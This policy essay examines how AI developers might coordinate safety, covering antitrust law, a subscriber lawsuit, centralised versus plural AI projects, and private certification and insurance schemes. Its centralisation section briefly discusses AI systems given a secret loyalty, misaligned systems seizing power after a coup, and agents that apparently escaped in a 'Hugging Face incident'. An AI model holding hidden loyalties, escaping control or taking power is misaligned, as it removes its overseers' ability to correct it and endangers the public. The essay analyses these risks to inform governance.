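Section 1 of the Sherman Act (1890) forbids agreements "in restraint of trade". Judges usually apply a "rule of reason", weighing an agreement's benefits to competition against its harms. They condemn a few kinds of agreement without hearing any justification, including those between competitors to fix prices or limit output. A coordinated pause in AI development looks a lot like an agreement to limit output.

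The legal risk depends on how developers arrange the pause. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) examines a scheme by researchers Jide Alaga and Jonas Schuett, who describe four versions of it. Under the scheme, when a model fails a test for dangerous capabilities, its developer stops work on it and other developers stop work on similar models. They investigate the danger and resume once they have met agreed safety thresholds.

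| Version | What makes developers pause | Antitrust risk, according to Felstead |
|---|---|---|
| Voluntary pausing | Public pressure on each company separately | Low, because there is no agreement |
| Pausing agreement | A contract between the companies | High, because judges may see a plain limit on output |
| Mutual auditor | Separate contracts with one auditor, who tells all of them when a model fails | Easier to defend, but one company's failure still halts another's work |
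| Pausing requirement | A law or regulation | None, because obeying the law is not a conspiracy |

Felstead, a fellow at the Center for Law & AI Risk, notes that the features that would make a pause work, such as commitments, verification and penalties for cheating, are also the evidence a plaintiff would need to prove an illegal agreement. Courts might not accept safety as a defence. In *National Society of Professional Engineers* (1978), engineers defended their ban on competitive bidding by arguing that cheap engineering was dangerous. The Supreme Court called this argument "a frontal assault on the basic policy of the Sherman Act".

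Felstead thinks a court might be more lenient with AI, because most of the people at risk have no part in the sale. But a company's lawyers would have to weigh that possibility against years of litigation and damages of three times the plaintiffs' losses.

### Amodei's waiver and the subscribers' lawsuit

Amodei asked Washington for a narrow waiver so that competitors could discuss safety without breaking the law. According to Constantin (2026), in *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down*, governments would have to permit the talks but not take part in them. Altman agreed that developers needed to pace frontier development and promised to give evaluators the same access that Anthropic had offered. Elon Musk, who runs SpaceXAI, posted that "Dario is right". Two days after Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not wait for an exemption or a new law. The next day OpenAI's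 policy chief, Chris Lehane, said the company had already been working with Anthropic and Google DeepMind for several weeks.

On 18 September four consumers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google in a federal court in California. Stan (2026) explains in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* that the suit, *Buist v. Anthropic*, relies almost entirely on public statements. The plaintiffs treat Amodei's essay as an offer and Altman's response as an acceptance, and they cite the request for a waiver as evidence that the companies knew the risk. They don't allege that the safety concerns are fake. They want an injunction and triple damages for themselves and other subscribers. No ruling had been reported by early December.

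The plaintiffs may struggle to prove an agreement. Companies that say they share a goal have not necessarily promised each other anything, and the courts have long allowed competitors to lobby together for a law. Matching a competitor's offer to admit evaluators does not limit output. Lehane's remark is more useful to the plaintiffs, depending on what the companies discussed in those weeks. The plaintiffs would also have to show that subscribers received worse models than they otherwise would have. Even a weak lawsuit can discourage cooperation, though, because it is expensive to defend.

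The government had little sympathy for the waiver. FTC chair Andrew Ferguson doubted the sincerity of companies that wanted both more regulation and an exemption from antitrust law, according to Law360's *FTC Chair Wary Of AI's Dual Push For Regs, Antitrust Shield*. In October the administration called the companies' approaches to Congress and regulators "moat-digging", as Law360 reported in *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. That article describes a broad exemption covering a coordinated slowdown, which goes well beyond permission to hold safety talks. Left-leaning critics of monopoly were just as suspicious. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

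President Trump preferred a voluntary accord on internal controls, audits and board oversight, which he and six AI companies signed on 29 September (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". An accord like this may make each company more careful, but it does not solve the problem in the table, because a company can keep every promise and still race.

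For *AI & Antitrust* (2026), published on 17 November, the U.S. Chamber of Commerce asked a panel of antitrust experts whether agreements to slow AI needed special protection. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from the antitrust agencies. One warned that industries have long used safety to justify standards that restrict competition. Another thought officials should not weigh lost competition against other social benefits, because they would soon find many more benefits to count. The same expert expected guidance to be slightly less political than an act of Congress, while another panellist wished for more confidence in today's agencies. The Chamber is a business lobby and chose the panel itself, so the result is not a poll of the profession. Still, one panellist took a position unusual for business, rejecting an exemption because the developers had shown they could not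 be trusted and the government should regulate them in advance.

### A request to pause cryptography research

In early December 2026 the New York Times reported that the NSA had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to pause their cryptography research and leave further work to a small team coordinating with the agency. The companies had told the government about weaknesses they had found, which they said posed no immediate threat to the public. They did not announce a pause in their joint statement on 5 December, but said they had restricted access to the findings and were adding safeguards to stop their models from helping people develop new attacks.

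A pause in one dangerous field is easier to defend than a general slowdown, since nobody can take back a published method for breaking encryption. But the NSA has a conflict of interest, because as a spy agency it could benefit from learning about a weakness before anyone repaired it. There is no evidence that this was its motive. A rule requiring the companies to report weaknesses to the makers of affected software within a fixed time would reduce the conflict.

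The cryptographer Shafi Goldwasser favoured careful disclosure but opposed slowing the research, because nobody can assume discoveries will stay in one country or a few companies. If she is right, a pause by OpenAI and Anthropic would mainly delay the repairs. The NSA is part of the department that had excluded Anthropic from its contracts, so Anthropic could reasonably wonder how voluntary the request was. The joint statement at least suggests that the two companies felt able to respond with measures of their own.

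### International inspectors

An international inspectorate could address the problem of foreign competitors. In 2023 Altman and two colleagues at OpenAI proposed overseeing the most advanced AI with a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. Inspectors could count advanced chips and monitor data centres' electricity use, because a large training run is hard to hide. Controlling a finished model would be much harder, because someone can copy it onto a few disks.

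States might use such a body for their own advantage. In 1999 American officials acknowledged to reporters that the United States had used United Nations weapons inspections in Iraq to spy on Saddam Hussein's government. The nuclear treaty let five countries keep their weapons while others promised never to build any. Amodei argues that pacing need not sacrifice America's lead, and he wants to coordinate with China while keeping export controls on it. A Chinese official could easily conclude that such an agreement was meant to preserve that lead.

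Inspectors can sometimes resist this pressure. In March 2003 the atomic agency reported that it had found no evidence of a revived Iraqi nuclear programme, contradicting the American government, but the United States invaded anyway. North Korea had expelled the agency's inspectors a few months earlier and tested a nuclear bomb in 2006. The record suggests that an AI inspectorate could tell countries much about one another but could not make a powerful country stop. In September the White House and China agreed to set up a hotline for reporting AI incidents, which requires much less of either side and may be a more realistic start.

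### Narrower agreements

Companies can already share some safety information. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's public models, and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, runs an information-sharing scheme. Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing law leaves more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. For example, companies that register a joint research venture with the government are judged under the rule of reason and face ordinary damages instead of triple damages. That protection generally does not cover a promise to restrict their other research, so it would help with shared tests but not with a pause.

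Sharing information raises few libertarian objections if companies are free to refuse. Companies would still have to be careful, because news that a competitor's model has failed a test also reveals that its release will be late. An independent evaluator could tell other companies about the weakness without naming the model or its release date. This would help companies make fewer mistakes without changing their incentive to race.

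The antitrust agencies could issue guidance on which discussions between companies are safe. The U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *The Prompt* (2026) reported in July that the Justice Department and the FTC were revising their 2000 guidelines on collaboration between competitors, which they had withdrawn in 2024. Published guidance would suit classical liberals better than a waiver for named companies, because a start-up could rely on the same text as Anthropic. But it would not bind state attorneys general or private plaintiffs like those in *Buist*. It would not protect companies in Europe either, where regulators stopped granting individual exemptions in 2004. Europe's antitrust chief has also argued that competition makes AI less risky, according to Law360's *EU Antitrust Chief Says AI Competition Mitigates Risk*.

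The companies could also open any agreement to every developer on equal terms. This would stop the founders from excluding newcomers outright, although the founders would still have written the terms, and newcomers would find it harder to pay for evaluators. Equal treatment would not necessarily satisfy a court, because the engineers' ban on competitive bidding also applied to all the society's members. A company that expects to win the race can stay outside a voluntary agreement. Making membership compulsory would turn the agreement into a regulation, and a state body would have to decide which companies had broken it.

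## Whether one central controller is safer than many developers

A government could let only one project build the most capable AI, rather than police an agreement among many developers. In 2024 a commission that advises Congress on China recommended a programme like the Manhattan Project to develop artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at every intellectual task. The commission wanted to fund private companies rather than close them, whereas full centralisation would merge the leading developers or shut down all but one.

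Supporters of centralised control argue from four premises:

1. One careless or malicious developer could cause a catastrophe that careful developers could neither prevent nor repair.
2. Each additional developer is therefore an additional chance of catastrophe.
3. Competition makes every developer less careful.
4. A government can protect one project from spies and thieves more easily than several.

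The conclusion that one central AI project would be safer than many follows only if the people running it are about as careful as the developers they replace and do not use it to cause a disaster themselves. Libertarians mostly attack these assumptions.

### Bostrom's urn of inventions

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *The Vulnerable World Hypothesis* (2019), compares invention to drawing balls from an urn. The balls drawn so far have been white (beneficial) or some shade of grey (harmful or mixed). A black ball would be a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it, and nobody can put a ball back. He imagines a world in which anyone could set off a nuclear explosion with a battery, a piece of metal and some glass. Real bombs need several kilograms of plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which is a large part of why only nine countries have nuclear weapons. Physicists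 could not have known that a bomb would need these materials before they did the research.

Bostrom's hypothesis is that if technology keeps advancing, it will at some point make the devastation of civilisation extremely likely, unless the world leaves its "semi-anarchic default condition". By devastation he means something at least as bad as the death of 15% of the world's population, or the loss of more than half of world output for over a decade. The default condition has three features:

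- States cannot reliably stop individuals or small groups from doing what the law forbids.
- No institution can reliably make states cooperate when their vital security interests are at stake.
- People and states have many different motives, and a few would destroy civilisation even at great cost to themselves.

Changing people's motives would not help much. If one person in a million were willing to cause mass destruction, there would be about 8,000 such people worldwide. Bostrom estimates that halving that number might reduce the risk by only 5 or 10%, because some technologies would need only one such person. In his view, that leaves two general remedies, which are extremely effective policing within states and strong governance between them.

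To illustrate such policing, Bostrom describes a society in which everyone wears a "freedom tag" with cameras and microphones. AI watches the recordings and alerts officers to suspicious behaviour. At about $140 per person each year, the system would cost less than 1% of world output. Bostrom doesn't recommend it but argues that a government might have to build it before the danger became visible, perhaps keeping it on standby. Libertarians would object to the standby version almost as much, since a later government could switch it on for other purposes.

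Bostrom considers his hypothesis an open question, though he thinks no one can reasonably be confident that it is false. He deliberately leaves out most of the case against stronger policing and world government, and gives no overall verdict on them. But he warns that a world government would be a single point of failure. If people with a harmful ideology captured it, they might never let anyone try an alternative.

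Bostrom's argument supports policing everyone who could cause a disaster, which is different from having one developer. A single American project would not stop a Chinese developer or someone with a stolen model, and a government could police several developers without merging them. One of his narrower suggestions is that a few closely monitored companies could make DNA to order, so that laboratories don't need their own machines. The equivalent for AI would be a few supervised companies that sell access to dangerous models but never release the weights.

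### Racing

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compare having one AGI project with having several in *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024), which they call a rough research note. It comes from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI. By "western" Hadshar and Davidson mostly mean American. They count development as centralised only if a single project does the initial large-scale training of models, so strict regulation of several developers does not qualify.

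Merging the American developers would end the race between them, though teams inside the merged project might still compete. Hadshar and Davidson expect a smaller benefit from merging because regulation could also slow the race. Competition also gives companies some reasons to be careful. They can gain by exposing faults in each other's models, publishing safety research, or selling safer products if customers can tell the difference.

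Customers may not reward safety much. In the forum discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, one commenter said that many people, himself included, had switched to more capable models that blatantly lied. One of the paper's authors agreed that this was evidence against relying on consumers, but doubted that an ordinary government project would do much better.

The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling American computing power might extend America's lead and give it time to pause before the most dangerous stage. But China might respond by merging its own developers, trying harder to steal American models, or blockading Taiwan, where factories make most of the world's advanced chips. A president who had created the project to beat China would also find it politically difficult to stop.

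Some commenters thought the best argument for a large government project was that it might be slow, which would give researchers longer to work on alignment. They argued over nuclear fusion, where governments concentrated their money on one reactor design for decades. One blamed this for the field's slow progress, while another thought fusion was just hard without modern materials and computers. A co-author replied that bureaucracy delays safety work along with everything else.

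### Security

Thieves who want a powerful model need to break into only one of the projects that have it. A commenter illustrated this with a 50% chance of breaking into any one project. If there were three, with different defences, the chance of getting into at least one would be 1 − 0.5³, or 87.5%. The thieves might have to divide their efforts, but even if that cut their chance against each project to 33%, they would still have a 70% chance overall. Three projects would be as secure as one only if the chance of breaking into each fell to about 21%.

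One project could also use the government's best protection. Hadshar and Davidson accept that this would make it harder to steal from, but they expect foreign governments to try harder and sooner. A single project might also give spies more people to recruit, with perhaps 1,000 employees compared with 300 across three companies of 100 each. An author added in the discussion that the government could probably give two to five projects strong protection, so the question is whether several projects can be secure enough.

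This is probably the best practical argument for having few developers, although it supports cutting their number from ten to three much more clearly than from three to one. It also depends on the government being willing to protect private companies without demanding control in return, which the Department of War's treatment of Anthropic in 2026 makes less certain.

### Power

Forethought argues that centralising AI development in one project would concentrate power in three ways. No competing developer would have both the expertise and the motive to expose wrongdoing. People outside the project would probably have worse access to advanced AI, because the project would not need to sell its best models to keep up with competitors. The project would also become closer to the executive, since a president can supervise one project much more closely than five.

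Anthropic's dispute with the Department of War shows why separate companies matter. In a single state project, there would have been no outside supplier to refuse the department's terms, explain why in public and sue. But OpenAI soon agreed to supply the department, so having several developers mainly made the disagreement public and allowed a court to examine it.

Davidson, Hadshar and their colleague Lukas Finnveden examined the most extreme danger in *AI-enabled coups* (2025). People who seize power have always needed others to carry out their orders. In August 1991, for example, Soviet hardliners tried to overthrow Mikhail Gorbachev, but elite troops would not storm the Russian parliament and the coup collapsed within three days. AI systems that can fight, spy and administer a country could make such refusals much less important. The researchers worry about three things in particular:

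- Leaders could openly build AI systems that are loyal to them personally instead of to the law.
- Someone could give AI systems a secret loyalty, which would survive as the systems spread through the government and helped to build their successors.
- A small group could have exclusive access to the most capable systems.

Centralisation makes exclusive access much easier and leaves fewer outside experts who could discover a secret loyalty. Hadshar and Davidson acknowledge, however, that a chief executive in a fierce race would have a good excuse for skipping the checks that might reveal such a loyalty.

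A coup could also lead to a loss of control over AI. A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* pointed out that plotters would have to trust AI systems to seize power for them, and could not easily have people supervise those systems. Misaligned systems could then take power for themselves. If so, people who mainly fear AI takeover also have a reason to worry about who controls a central project.

The Competitive Enterprise Institute argues that the greatest danger may be a government made more powerful by AI, rather than AI itself. AI makes it much cheaper to collect information about people, monitor them and predict what they will do. Governments have often failed to control their citizens because they lacked the staff, and AI could remove that limit. Bostrom's freedom tags, for instance, would be impractical if people had to watch all the recordings.

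The institute does not estimate the danger from either the state or an engineered pandemic, so it gives little reason to think the state is the greater danger. Its argument is also only partly about centralisation, since a government can buy surveillance software from competing firms. Limits on what the state may do with AI would address the danger from the state more directly than keeping many developers in business.

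### A tentative verdict

Hadshar and Davidson's firmest conclusion is that nobody should be confident that centralisation would be good. Their best guess is that it is "probably net bad", because the concentration of power outweighs benefits that they expect to be small. They say they could be wrong if several projects are impossible to secure, if regulation fails to slow the race between companies, or if someone designs a central project that resists abuse. They also put the chance of catastrophe from misaligned AI below 10%, a lower estimate than many researchers give, and they have not modelled how the risks compare.

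Some commenters thought this estimate decided the question, because if AI systems are likely to escape human control, how careful the first successful project is matters more than who was supposed to be in charge. In a later comment, one author said they had become more worried about racing and thought two projects were probably better than either one or six.

Hadshar and Davidson think the quality of either arrangement matters more than the number of projects, and that both need a competent government to work well, whether to run one project or to regulate several. A libertarian who expects the government to do either job badly therefore has to compare the bad versions. A badly regulated market could still contain a careful developer and a company willing to expose the others, both of which a badly run monopoly might lack.

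### Five projects or one

Suppose five projects each have an independent 2% chance of causing a catastrophe. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.98⁵, or about 9.6%. A single project would have a 2% chance, so centralising seems to remove almost four fifths of the risk.

If centralising also adds a chance, *a*, that somebody uses the project to set up a permanent dictatorship, the two arrangements are equally risky when 0.98 × (1 − *a*) = 0.98⁵, which makes *a* about 7.8%. Five projects are safer than one if *a* is higher than that.

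This comparison works only if the abuse is as bad as the catastrophe, so pressure on a broadcaster or a vindictive contract decision would not count. That makes 7.8% a high threshold, but it covers the whole life of the project, and the chance of abuse accumulates with each new president.

The calculation assumes that the projects' risks are independent, the projects are equally careful, and dictatorship and catastrophe are equally bad. The table changes one thing at a time.

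| Change | Risk of catastrophe with five projects | Risk of catastrophe with one | Added risk of abuse that makes them equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9.6% | 2% | 7.8% |
| Half of each project's risk comes from a flaw they all share | 5.9% | 2% | 3.9% |
| Competition raises each of the five projects' risk to 3% | 14.1% | 2% | 12.4% |
| Racing China raises the single project's risk to 4% | 9.6% | 4% | 5.8% |
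| Dictatorship is half as bad as the catastrophe | 9.6% | 2% | 15.5% |
| There would otherwise be two projects, not five | 4.0% (two projects) | 2% | 2.0% |

The least realistic assumption is that projects fail independently. Developers train their models in similar ways and hire each other's researchers, so the same mistake could cause all of them to fail. If they always failed together, five projects would have the same 2% risk as one, and centralising would not reduce it. The last row shows that most of the benefit comes from going from five projects to two, which removes 5.6 percentage points of risk. Going from two to one removes only another 2.

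The calculation also leaves out any good that one developer might do for the others. In the discussion of *Should there be just one western AGI project?*, a commenter compared each new project to a draw from Bostrom's urn. An author replied that a single responsible developer might find a reliable alignment method and share it, or prove to everyone that ordinary training produces dangerous AI. If each project had an independent 40% chance of finding such a method, there would be a 92% chance that at least one of five projects found one.

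The commenter doubted that companies would give such valuable knowledge to competitors, and asked what would make the careless ones use it. The author still thought one good developer was more likely to save the rest than one bad developer was to ruin them, at least for the next few years. But this could reverse once AI systems could design weapons capable of destroying the world.

### Wide access with strong defences

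Some people think there are alternatives to both a single controller and an unprotected free-for-all. In *My Techno-Optimism* (2023), Vitalik Buterin, co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, proposed "defensive acceleration". He wants to speed up technologies that protect people without putting anyone in charge of them, such as better air filtering, faster vaccines and software that can be mathematically proven free of certain flaws. Bostrom had earlier supported speeding up protective technologies and slowing dangerous ones. Buterin adds a strong preference for defences that do not depend on a central authority.

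In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that attempts to keep powerful AI in a few hands will eventually fail, because the knowledge is widespread and the cost of reaching a given level of ability keeps falling. A society that had relied on those restrictions would then have few other defences. Narayanan and Kapoor prefer resilience, meaning many overlapping protections outside the model. An email filter, for example, can stop a fraudulent message whether a person or an AI system wrote it.

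AI's ability to attack software is an early test of this approach. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed were sponsored by the Chinese state had used Claude to attack about thirty organisations. The model did 80 to 90% of the work, and a small number of the attacks succeeded. Anthropic noticed and closed the accounts, which it could do because Claude runs on servers the company can monitor. Nobody can cut off a hacker's access to a model the hacker has downloaded.

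The limited release of Mythos showed that a model's hacking ability can also help defenders. But Anthropic's partners had a head start only because Anthropic withheld the model from everyone else. If it had published the weights on the first day, attackers and defenders would have been searching for the same flaws at the same time, and a hospital can take months to install a patch. This head start was also temporary, since by June other developers offered models with advanced hacking abilities.

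This evidence supports letting defenders use a dangerous model first and widening access later. It gives less support to immediate access for everyone, and little to permanent control by one project. The Hugging Face incident is another reason not to rely on one controller. A central project's agents could escape as OpenAI's did, and stronger defences elsewhere would then be the only protection.

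Defence is easier in software than in most fields. A company can send a fix to millions of computers in a day, but nobody can vaccinate millions of people that quickly. Bostrom points out that developing protective technology faster does not solve the problem if attackers still have the advantage once both sides' technology has matured. For engineered diseases, supporters of resilience may still need some restrictions on what AI models will help people do.

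Buterin accepts that defences may not be ready in time. In a January 2025 essay, he suggested fitting the chips used in large data centres with a device that needs weekly approval from three international bodies. Withholding approval could cut the world's available computing power by 90 to 99% for a year or two. The approval would apply to every chip or none, so officials could not use it to punish one company. This is an unusually direct answer to the fear of politicisation, but every major country would have to accept the chips, and the three bodies might never agree that an emergency had arrived.

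### Safety features for a central project

If a government centralised AI anyway, it could try to make the project safer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Sarah Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) proposes seven safety features, drawing on interviews with specialists in AI safety and governance. She takes no position on whether centralisation is likely or wise. Her main concerns are loss of control and misuse of the models, so the test in the last column of the table differs from hers.

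| Feature | What it requires | Would it restrain a president? |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | Regular risk reports, an emergency channel, and a formal process for staff who disagree | Somewhat, if staff can report political misuse |
| Pauses | Any technical worker can halt training briefly, and longer halts need senior approval | Briefly |
| Expert board | Approval by a large majority before each major stage of a model's development | Only while its members can resist him |
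| Audit and risk monitoring | Separate teams to check the rules and estimate the danger | Somewhat, if Congress sees the results |
| Crisis planning | Plans for threats of war, theft of a model, Chinese AGI and an internal coup | Not if he leads the coup |
| Verification research | Technology for checking that countries obey AI treaties | No |
| Limits on automated research | Firm limits on AI systems' authority and on how fast they may speed up research | Only indirectly |

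The board would have the most power. Congress would authorise it to stop the project from training a larger model or putting an existing one to new uses. The project would stop unless researchers presented evidence that the next stage was safe. This would put the burden of proof on the developer, as the FDA did with thalidomide.

Hastings-Woodhouse models the board on two American nuclear safety bodies, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. Each has five seats, and no party may hold more than three. She published her proposal nine months before the Supreme Court decided *Slaughter*. After that ruling, a president who disliked the board's decisions could probably dismiss its members, even though Congress had given them binding authority.

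The board's remit would be a problem even if its members kept their jobs. Hastings-Woodhouse wants them to stick to technical safety as far as possible and leave strategic uses of AI to others, partly to keep the board from becoming too powerful. But a model that reliably followed a president's unlawful orders might pass every technical test, because the danger would come from the president and not from a loss of control over the model.

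Her plan for responding to an internal coup has a similar weakness. It might involve an emergency shutdown or military intervention, which could work against a group of rogue engineers. It may not work against a president, who commands the armed forces and would have sole authority to order an immediate halt. She says the wider risks of concentrated power deserve serious attention but are outside her scope.

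Auditors and whistleblowers would be more useful against political abuse. Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a special inspector general (an official who investigates a particular federal programme) and wants protection for contractors who report dangers in good faith. But in January 2025 Trump dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required notice. A judge later ruled that the dismissals broke the law but did not reinstate the inspectors. A whistleblower would also have trouble proving a technical accusation if no independent developer had the skill and equipment to test it.

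The safety rules might also defeat the government's reason for creating the project. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks researchers cannot yet produce convincing evidence that much more advanced systems are safe, so following her rules would probably mean long pauses. She accepts those pauses, but a president who had centralised AI to beat China might not, and worried researchers would have no competing project to move to.

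Forethought suggests limiting the power that a central project could abuse. The project would do only the initial training and safety tests, and would have to share models almost as good as its best with several private companies, which would adapt them and sell access. This would spread the benefits and let outsiders examine the technology. But the government could change the sharing policy, whereas companies in a competitive market have to sell good models to survive.

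## Designs meant to limit capture and political abuse

A central project would put almost all the power over AI in one place. Most designs for overseeing several developers split that power instead, so that no single official or company can misuse all of it.

### Dean Ball's private certifiers

Under private governance, private organisations set and check safety standards, usually under rules made by the state. Dean Ball proposed a version for AI in April 2025, when he was a fellow at the Mercatus Center and at Fathom, an organisation that campaigns for the idea. He feared that AI companies would not be the only ones to capture a central agency. Lawyers, doctors, teachers and media companies would lobby it too, because AI threatens their incomes. Ball (2025), in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, sets out a scheme with these steps:

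1. A legislature creates a commission of government technology officials and outside experts.
2. The commission licenses several private bodies, judging their technical competence and independence from industry.
3. A developer can choose to join one of these bodies, which publishes safety standards and audits the developer every year.
4. A certified developer gains protection from negligence and similar lawsuits over harm that other people cause by misusing its models.
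5. The private body can withdraw the protection from a developer that breaks its standards.
6. The commission can revoke the licence of a body that neglects its work, and every developer it certified then loses the protection.

Developers would still be liable for gross negligence, for deceit, and for harm done by a model that escaped from their own computers.

Ball expects competing bodies to discover better ways of testing AI than one agency would. To limit political interference, he would give the commission no broad power to make rules. A company that fell out with the president could also leave the scheme and keep selling its models. But a reckless developer could leave too, and nobody in the scheme could then stop it from releasing a dangerous model. The developer would still face lawsuits, but these are a weak deterrent when the harm could exceed everything it owns.

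Ball wants developers to avoid lax certifiers, so under his proposal they would share the penalty when a certifier loses its licence. He admits this penalty is blunt, and officials might not dare to use it. If four of the five leading developers used the same certifier, revoking its licence would expose most of the industry to lawsuits at once. A president could also exploit the shared penalty by threatening the licence of a certifier whose clients included a company he disliked. The other clients would then have good reason to demand that the certifier expel that company.

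### Regulatory markets

*Regulatory Markets* (Hadfield and Clark, 2026) would require every company to hire a licensed private regulator. Gillian Hadfield is a legal scholar at Johns Hopkins University, and Jack Clark is a co-founder of Anthropic, which would be subject to the scheme. The government would set the outcome, such as a maximum accident rate for driverless cars, and license regulators that showed their methods achieved it. The regulators would compete on cost and efficiency, since all of them would have to meet the government's standard. In Ball's scheme, by contrast, the private bodies write the standards themselves and attract developers with legal protection.

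Hadfield and Clark's division of labour suits a government that can recognise a good result but does not know how to produce one. It works well for driverless cars, which have enough accidents for officials to compare one regulator's clients with another's. Catastrophes are too rare for such comparisons. Suppose one private regulator leaves a 1% risk of catastrophe each year and a better one leaves 0.1%. The chance of ten years without a catastrophe is about 90% under the first and 99% under the second, so officials would learn very little from a quiet decade about which was better.

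For biological weapons, Hadfield and Clark would therefore have a group of experts judge whether a regulator's tests justify "high confidence" that a model is safe. This is a reasonable substitute, but it gives the experts much of the discretion that worries critics of licensing. Hadfield and Clark also warn that an industry of two or three developers may be too small to support several competing regulators.

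In *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, Hadfield (2026) argues that private regulators are probably no easier to capture than public ones, because a regulator that loses its licence loses all its business. She compares them with FINRA, the private body that polices American stockbrokers under the supervision of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC). But FINRA has no competitors, and the SEC must approve its rules. Some scholars think FINRA has come to resemble a government agency, and private AI regulators could do the same.

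### The rating agencies

Credit rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay a bond. They mostly charged investors for this until the 1970s, when they began charging the companies that issued the bonds. Government rules encouraged or required many financial institutions to hold highly rated bonds, so issuers needed good ratings and could take their business to whichever agency offered them. Moody's later downgraded 83% of the mortgage securities it had given its top rating in 2006.

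Hadfield and Clark blame weak oversight, noting that the agencies were shielded from liability for their mistakes. They would have the government watch private regulators closely and revoke the licences of bad ones. This would help, but the conflict of interest would remain because developers would still choose and pay their regulators. Ball's scheme has the same problem and sets no public standard for judging the result. His rules on staff with financial ties to AI companies would not remove a certifier's incentive to keep its clients.

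An experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories had to hire their own pollution auditors, suggests a better remedy. Esther Duflo and three other economists worked with the state regulator to change the system for about half of 473 factories. The regulator randomly assigned auditors to these factories, paid the auditors from a common fund and rechecked some of their readings. Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on soot and dust, but the true figure was 59%. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to falsely report that a factory complied, and the factories cut their pollution.

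A government could assign AI evaluators in the same way and pay them from a levy on developers. Random assignment would also leave officials little chance to send a hostile evaluator to a company they disliked. But it would end the competition for clients that Hadfield and Clark, like Ball, rely on to keep costs down. Random assignment may also be politically difficult. In 2010 the US Senate voted for a board that would assign rating agencies to new securities, but Congress replaced the provision with a study, and the SEC never adopted the plan.

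### Laws that use private verifiers

California has come closest to enacting Ball's idea. The California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) names Fathom as the bill's source. According to BillTrack50's *CA SB813*, an early version would have let the state's attorney general appoint private bodies for renewable three-year terms. LegiPlex's *California Senate Bill SB813* adds that certification might have protected developers in civil lawsuits.

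The governor signed a later version on 9 September 2026, according to GovBuddy's *Senate Bill No. 813* (2026). CIO Dive describes it as a framework for private organisations to check whether AI systems comply with state law, and mentions no protection from lawsuits. A companion law, AB 1405, creates a public register of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence. Developers may therefore gain little from certification beyond a better reputation, unless insurers or customers start to demand it.

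Other states have gone in different directions:

- Virginia ordered a study of licensed verifiers, with a report due by 1 November 2026, in the Virginia General Assembly's *Chapter 426*.
- Connecticut authorised a voluntary pilot in May, according to Fathom's *Independent Verification Goes Mainstream*.
- Illinois will require independent safety audits of frontier developers with revenue above $500 million, under a law that MeriTalk SLG reports will take effect on 1 January 2027.
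- A bill in the New York State Senate would add outside verifiers to the state's frontier law and have officials review the rules for them every year.

In Congress, Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan published a draft bill in June. Under the bill, CAISI, the federal testing centre, would license the verifiers. A verifier that found an imminent threat would tell the US attorney general, who could ask a court to stop the model. Having to persuade a judge would make it harder to block a model for political reasons. Fathom contrasts this with Anthropic's plan, under which the government could block a model, and OpenAI's, under which it could only advise. OpenAI would also let developers hire their own auditors, who would not need a government licence. This is the arrangement most like that of the rating agencies.

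Fathom now wants verification to be compulsory for catastrophic risks and voluntary for ordinary harm to people and property. It concedes that a competitive market suits the voluntary part better. Ball also changed his proposal. In June 2026, shortly before he joined OpenAI, he suggested that government-certified auditors check each developer against its own published safety framework, according to SmarterX. Officials would need to know less under this design, but a developer could make its audit easier by committing to less in its framework.

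### Compulsory insurance

An insurer has more reason than a rating agency to be strict, because it pays for the losses when it misjudges a risk. In the nineteenth century an insurer in Hartford, Connecticut, sent engineers to inspect the steam boilers it covered. An AI insurer could charge developers less if they tested their models well. Insurance works best for harms that are frequent, limited in size and mostly unrelated to one another, such as a chatbot's bad tax advice or an error in a medical record.

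Insurers run into trouble when many claims arrive together. Suppose an insurer covers 1,000 businesses, each with a 1% chance of losing $1 million in a year. It expects to pay $10 million whether or not the losses are connected, but it must hold more money if they are.

| | Losses are independent | One shared flaw causes every loss |
|---|---|---|
| Expected claims | $10 million | $10 million |
| Likely pattern | About ten claims every year | No claims in 99 years out of 100, then 1,000 at once |
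| Money needed in a bad year | About $20 million | $1 billion |

Businesses that use the same AI model are closer to the second case than drivers with separate cars are. Insurers also lack records of how often such flaws occur. In January 2026 Verisk, which drafts standard policies for American insurers, introduced optional clauses that exclude generative AI from ordinary business cover. Ball recalls that in the 1980s, uncertainty about lawsuits left vaccine makers, day-care centres and towns unable to buy affordable insurance, and sometimes unable to buy any.

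A government can cover the largest losses itself. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers began excluding terrorism, and Congress agreed to share large losses with them. Insurers pay nothing in advance for this protection. A similar scheme for AI would keep insurance available, but if the protection were free, premiums would no longer reflect the risk of catastrophe. AI companies and their insurers would both have reason to lobby for it.

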